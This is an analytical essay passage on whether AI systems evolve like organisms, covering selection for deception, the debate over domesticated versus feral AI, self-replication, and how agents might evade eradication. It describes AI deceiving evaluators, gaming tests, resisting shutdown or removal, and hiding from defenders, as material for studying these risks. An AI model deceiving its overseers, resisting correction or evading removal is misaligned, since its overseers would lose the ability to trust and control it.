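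Better designs can still displace a locked one. In one of Harris's examples, the programs that keep improving have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each also produces a locked line. Together the locked copies take over, but each locked line eventually loses its share to a newer one.

A locked copy keeps whatever learning is stored in its file, but it can't pass on anything it learns later, because that would change the design. This does no harm in the model, where a locked design's fitness never changes, but in a changing world the lineage could be stuck with outdated habits.

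The fittest design also does not have to be the safest. The model leaves out random disasters that strike a whole type. The risky type from the earlier example grows faster on average than the safe type, so locked copies of it would take over, and the next shared disaster would destroy them all.

### Selection for deception

Harris also considers what happens when people decide which programs to copy and some programs can deceive them. In this version, each program has a capability and a strategy for deception. The two change independently from one generation to the next, and a program's fitness is the sum of what they contribute:

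f = f_C + f_D

If η-locking holds and fitness is bounded, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge to their highest reachable values. Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5. A program reaches the maximum fitness of 2 only if both contributions are at their maximum, so an honest program with maximum capability has a fitness of 1.5 and loses to an equally capable program that also deceives.

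Deceptive programs eventually outcompete honest ones even if deception adds very little to fitness, but this could happen slowly. If deception raises fitness from 2 to 2.01, deceptive programs need about 1,400 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half the population. The result also depends on capability and deception being independent. If the best deceptive strategy adds 0.5 to fitness but uses computing time that would have added 0.6 through useful work, honest programs outcompete deceptive ones.

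*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports experiments with six language-model agents in 50 competitive scenarios. When the agents revised their own strategies to gain more, they drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could also work. This supports the idea that competition can reward deception, but the experiments don't test the theorem, which concerns programs that design successors and people who decide how many of them to run.

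As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. A program would then gain nothing by impressing people. Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the task, and Ofria's organisms, which stopped replicating whenever an automatic test measured them, show how selection can produce such behaviour. Many useful qualities, including honesty, are also hard to measure automatically.

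Better tests alone may not be enough. In the simulations reported in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), better detection of misaligned beliefs reduced the share of deceptive beliefs, but it also lowered fitness and had only a borderline effect on how good the models' values actually were.

### Where the results weaken

Harris proves that if people do manage to reward usefulness, average usefulness settles at the level expected of the fittest programs. The proof assumes that a program's expected usefulness changes smoothly with its fitness and has upper and lower limits. The second condition fails if one bad program can cause a catastrophe. This matters because the convergence theorem covers almost all programs, so a few exceptions may remain and pull down the average. If each normal program does 1 unit of good and one in a million does 10 million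 units of harm, the average is about −9 units per program.

The convergence theorem requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, a new program can be so much fitter than its predecessors that its successors vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies. Suppose that 10 per cent of each breakthrough program's successors are locked copies, 1 per cent are an even fitter program, and 89 per cent are failures with a fitness of zero. If fitness rises fast enough from one breakthrough to the next, failures make up nearly 89 per cent of the population in every generation, while average fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that average fitness must reach ever higher peaks when there is no upper limit, but leaves open whether it can keep falling back between them.

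Even with a fixed supply of hardware, fitness is unbounded if people keep favouring each breakthrough over the previous one by a large factor, because only the ratios between programs' fitnesses affect their shares. A cap on how strongly people can favour any program would provide the necessary limit on fitness.

The model also leaves out much of what capable programs might do, such as communicate, form coalitions, merge their code, or adjust the successors they propose to what their rivals or the people in charge are doing. The people in the model don't respond to the programs' behaviour either. In reality, a program that learned of a new test might design its successors to pass it, and people might then change the test again. Qₙₘ and f would then depend on each other, but the proofs treat both as fixed.

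## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve unsupervised

In Harris's model, people decide how many copies of each program to run. A dispute began in 2023 over how far such control can shape what evolves. One side thinks that competition between developers already selects for AI systems that protect themselves. The other compares AI systems to farm animals, whose owners decide which of them breed.

### The argument from competition

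Hendrycks argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Behaviour is "selfish" here if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

The first premise rests on Lewontin's three conditions. Companies and users want different things from AI, so systems vary. Developers build new systems from old ones or imitate them, so systems resemble their predecessors. People adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks concludes that selection is certain and that only its strength is in question. Selection will be stronger if there are many different systems, if they change quickly, and if developers compete hard.

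For the second premise, Hendrycks imagines one system that is easy to switch off and another so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. People are more likely to remove the first, so the second is more likely to remain and be copied. Similarly, a system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, and may lose business to that system.

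Hendrycks doubts that developers are free to refuse to copy such systems. A company that chooses a safer but less competitive system may lose its market to a rival. Military leaders might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they thought the alternative was certain defeat. People make these choices, but competition largely determines them, so Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

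The historical evidence shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that self-preservation increased. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned from games or text, which made them more capable but harder to understand.

Hendrycks also accepts that selfishness in this sense need not include self-preservation. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps spread the information it shares with its hive. So if the argument is right, an AI system will protect a particular instance only where that instance's survival leads to more copies.

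### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They object that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI evolves, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what reproduces.

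Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" to make the difference between breeding and unsupervised evolution precise. In this space, populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a typical Darwinian population, changes are small and undirected, and offspring inherit from one or two parents. AI engineers, by contrast, often make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from many earlier systems. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be whether intelligent agents decide what reproduces.

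A population counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with variations. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated populations aren't necessarily safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and could breed AI weapons.

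They also deny that competition makes selection blind. Airlines compete partly on safety, and customers, engineers and regulators have together made flying much safer. Hendrycks also cites US commercial aviation, where deaths fell by 95 per cent in 20 years, but he uses it to argue for regulating AI. The example therefore supports the claims that competition can coexist with safety and that safety may need rules that apply to every competitor.

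Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can fail in more ways than an aircraft or a reactor, and that engineers understand AI much less well. They reply that plant breeders knew nothing of DNA either, but they acknowledge that some potato varieties turned poisonous.

A system might also hide its selfishness from whoever selects it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to have a motive to hide it. Selection could explain the selfishness only if each generation became slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it. But selection can produce concealment without a motive. Ofria's digital organisms had no aims to hide, yet they evolved to stop replicating whenever the test environment measured them.

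The domestication argument depends on human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without it could evolve a drive to preserve themselves and would be a grave danger. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Selection would still continue, because lineages that design their successors can grow at different rates, as in Harris's theorems.

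### Evolvable AI and the exchange of July 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. The Living Library describes evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder settings, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, where selection arises from an open environment. One ecosystem example is Tierra, a digital world where self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and where parasites evolved. Researchers kept Tierra isolated but did not choose which programs reproduced.

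HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the paper's warning that an evolving agent can be dangerous without being very intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects. The paper also warns that AI could evolve faster than animals because it can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

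In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks says a language model might work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find code that does it. He compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated lineages.

Boudry and Friederich treat sharing between lineages as a reason to consider AI evolution less Darwinian. Habits that spread beyond a lineage do partly escape selection between lineages, but they can also reach many agents quickly, which would matter more to someone trying to remove feral agents.

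Boudry responded in PNAS with the letter *Domesticated, not feral*, a condensed version of the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quote the letter's central objection, that their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" is overstated. They point to the tests in which AI systems copied themselves. They grant that this ability didn't evolve, but argue that it makes a move to an ecosystem setting possible.

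### Many breeders

Anyone can modify and share an open-weight model, and many people influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, many of whom had no conscious plan. Many breeders with different tastes may even make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish, since dogs bred this way developed in many directions.

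This works for traits on which breeders' tastes differ, but not for a trait that helps systems stay in use whatever their owners want. Suppose companies review their software agents every quarter and remove 10 per cent of the ordinary ones but only 5 per cent of the entangled ones, because removing those is disruptive. They fill each vacancy by copying an agent picked at random from all those in use before the review. Entangled agents will grow from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 23 years, even if nobody wanted them.

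Buyers could stop this by avoiding entangled agents when they fill vacancies, but only if they chose any given entangled agent less than half as often as an ordinary one.

People make every decision in this example, so it isn't blind selection in Boudry's sense. Yet their decisions favour a trait that nobody is selecting for, much as Darwin's "unconscious selection" did in farm animals. Whether self-preservation spreads depends on whether the selectors notice it and act against it. The example also shows how slow weak selection can be. The entanglement will never become common if developers replace whole generations of products every year or two and the new ones don't inherit it.

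Some selectors also have bad aims, such as getting round content filters or attacking computers. Boudry compares their products to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, and blames human intentions for the harm. That may be right, but an agent that criminals have bred to avoid removal is no easier to remove than one that evolved the ability without supervision.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

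Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current research is moving closer to an ecosystem setting. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and join an archive of possible parents. None of these agents reproduces in the wild, and Boudry objects that people set the two benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. One benchmark consists of real software bugs to fix, and the other of coding challenges.

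Boudry is right if breeding means controlling reproduction, because the designers wrote the rule for choosing parents. They have less control over variation, since language models propose the changes, but a corn breeder doesn't choose mutations either. The system would be closer to an ecosystem if its agents could alter the benchmarks, change the rule for choosing parents or run copies elsewhere.

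Breeding AI systems deliberately doesn't guarantee that they will have the traits their designers want. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare Darwinian evolution, Lamarckian evolution and evolution that agents direct themselves. It warns that if the selection criterion is mistaken, more capable AI systems may reach the behaviour it favours sooner, without correcting the mistake. If a benchmark accidentally rewarded agents for resisting interruption, agents that were good at improving themselves might therefore learn to resist sooner than agents that changed at random.

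### Selecting for capability

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the comparison between AI systems and domestic animals fails because animals were selected for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect breeders' control over reproduction. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is the advantage that lets people control animals.

Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program's ability is confined to chess. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because these will be more useful. A system that can plan and write code is also better equipped to get around restrictions. Boudry argues more convincingly that being able to escape doesn't give a system a reason to escape, though the argument from goals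 suggests that some systems will have such a reason.

We can express the disagreement as one about the correlation, r, between capability and controllability among the systems a developer might copy. Suppose both traits follow a bell curve, copies inherit them fully, and the developer copies the most capable 38 per cent. Average capability then rises by about one standard deviation per generation, and average controllability changes by about r standard deviations. If r is zero, as the chess example suggests, controllability stays the same. If r is −0.3, it falls by about 0.3 standard deviations each generation.

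The developer can prevent this by giving controllability some weight. Let each system's score be

capability + k × controllability

with both traits measured in standard deviations. Controllability stays level when k = −r, and capability then rises by √(1 − r²) standard deviations per generation. With r at −0.3, the developer gives up only about 5 per cent of its progress. With r at −0.8, it gives up 40 per cent.

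Selecting for capability therefore need not weaken control if developers can measure controllability and are willing to give up some progress. If Hendrycks is right, they may not be willing, since even a 5 per cent handicap may matter in a close race.

Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers observe what a system does without knowing what produces it. Such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years.

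Farmers who bred crops could survive an occasional bad harvest. In an AI system, a fault that appears once in a million uses has about a 99 per cent chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests, and will then appear about 1,000 times in a billion uses. That may be tolerable if each failure spoils one document, but if one failure could release a self-replicating agent, the experience of dog breeders gives little reason to think that breeding AI systems is safe.

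The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that it could give AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver reproduce, whereas deceiving people doesn't affect how far a deployed language model spreads. This overstates the difference, because developers use test results and user ratings to decide which versions to build on, so a tendency to mislead evaluators can affect which versions have successors. Boudry is more convincing in noting that AI companies train against deceptive behaviour, though they can only do this when they detect it.

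### Why eradication can fail

If AI systems went feral, people would try to remove them. The *Evolvable AI* paper warns that any imperfect method of control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and doubts that anyone could eradicate feral AI. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated.

Suppose 10,000 feral agents multiply by 1.26 a day, as in the earlier example of household devices. Defenders begin to remove half of them daily, so their numbers fall by 37 per cent a day. One agent has a heritable change that slows its copying by 5 per cent but lets defenders remove only 10 per cent of its lineage each day. The change was a handicap before the removals began, but now the lineage grows by about 8 per cent a day.

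The ordinary agents disappear after about 20 days. If the resistant lineage survives its first few days, when it has very few members, the population will return to 10,000 agents after about 124 days, and removing half of the ordinary agents will no longer help.

Defenders can improve their odds by acting early, while the population is small. If one agent in 10,000 carries such a change, the chance that at least one is resistant is about 63 per cent in a population of 10,000, but 1 per cent in a population of 100. Defenders can also use two methods at once, as doctors combine drugs against tuberculosis. If resistance to each method is equally rare and arises independently, the chance that any of 10,000 agents resists both is about one in 10,000.

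These calculations assume that resistance arises by chance. But an agent that learns can notice that others are disappearing, change its behaviour and record the change in notes that its copies inherit. If unrelated agents also read the notes, one discovery can protect them all, and resistance to two methods is no longer so unlikely.

Eradication campaigns affect which kind of resistance evolves as well as how strongly selection favours it. If defenders are sure to find every agent within a day, selection will favour agents that make more copies before then, even if those agents are no better at protecting themselves. If more visible agents are more likely to be removed, selection will favour hiding.

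### The malware precedent

Computer viruses are the closest existing thing to feral AI. Boudry points out that defenders have been in an arms race with malware for decades and that, although some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, there has been no truly catastrophic outcome. Defenders usually catch up long before a new virus infects every computer. Boudry expects the same with feral AI, and expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt it down.

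The comparison with computer viruses is less reassuring than it seems, because Boudry and Friederich themselves list most of these viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. The viruses copy themselves at different rates but have no source of mutation. Improvements come mainly from the people who write them, and a virus that only disguises its code doesn't become better at anything else. The history of malware therefore shows that defenders can cope with replicators that people redesign, but it is much weaker evidence that they could cope with replicators that redesign themselves.

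In another respect, feral AI would be at a disadvantage to computer viruses. A virus can be a tiny file that runs on almost any computer, while an AI agent needs powerful hardware or access to a hosted model.

Boudry also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory. Boudry treats humans' hunting of several large animals to extinction as an exception in which one side was far more intelligent. On this view, feral AI would face domesticated AI of similar ability. That depends on the domesticated AI staying both capable and controllable, which is part of what the two sides of the debate dispute. A parasite can also do enormous harm without wiping out its host.

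### Precaution and thresholds

Müller and colleagues argue for regulation now, on the precautionary principle that uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm from doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution killed many people. Even so, Boudry endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree in practice mainly about breeder settings, because *Evolvable AI* calls for absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Such a rule would also affect people who copy and modify open-weight models.

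They also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say they meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects feral AI to be equally hard to predict. If he is right, banning particular routes would leave gaps but could still reduce the number of escapes.

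Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but too vague to enforce. They propose that regulators assess five properties of a system:

- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting itself;
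- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, sales or success in evading removal;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud servers or robots.

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep records of each lineage, including its prompts, memories and model merges. Before release, they would have to show that an agent can't acquire cloud servers or deploy itself without supervision, and that shutdown still works in unfamiliar conditions.

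The five properties alone would not distinguish breeding from unsupervised evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has inheritance, variation and selection, but people control which agents reproduce. The release conditions address that control more directly. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds ways to measure change over time, such as the share of a population that exceeds a risk threshold. It also separates the rate of harmful incidents from their total number, which can rise just because people use a system more.

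A natural threshold for ferality would be an average of one further copy made by each unauthorised copy before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use a similar average for infections. If the average is below 1, every outbreak eventually ends. An escaped agent leads to four more copies on average before its lineage dies out if the figure is 0.8, and to only a quarter of a copy if it is 0.2.

After 1,000 escapes, this comes to 4,000 copies in the first case and 250 in the second. Each copy is another chance to produce a variant that makes more than one copy of itself on average. This supports part of the comparison with COVID-19, because repeated small escapes can be dangerous even if none of the original agents could sustain an outbreak.

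### What each side predicts about self-preservation

The three positions have different implications for how self-preservation should change over successive generations of AI systems.

| Position | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks: competition already selects for selfish AI | Systems become harder to shut down or replace, even where developers would prefer otherwise, and most of all where competition is fierce | Self-preservation falls over many generations of fierce competition, including in tests that systems can't recognise |
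| Boudry and Friederich: AI is domesticated | Self-preservation stays rare while people control copying and select against it | It builds up over generations under human control, because the versions people keep have more of it than those they discard |
| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry: control can erode or fail | Selection for capability makes control harder, and partial eradication makes feral agents harder to remove | Capability rises for many generations with no loss of control, or freely evolving agents stay equally easy to remove under partial eradication |

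The SURVIVAL results don't establish whether AI systems are bred or evolve unsupervised. Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preservation far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, as we would expect from domestication, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The newer model might also be better at recognising tests, which could explain its lower rate. High rates in some models support Hendrycks only if selection produced them.

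Developers could test the first two positions with their own records, because they usually try many candidate versions before choosing which to build on. Suppose the candidates resist shutdown in 15 per cent of tests on average, but the ones the developer chooses resist in 20 per cent. In the Price equation, the selection term is then +5 percentage points. If further training brings the successors down to 8 per cent, the transmission term is −12 points. Selection would have favoured self-preservation, as Hendrycks argues, but the developer would have kept it under control, as Boudry and Friederich argue.
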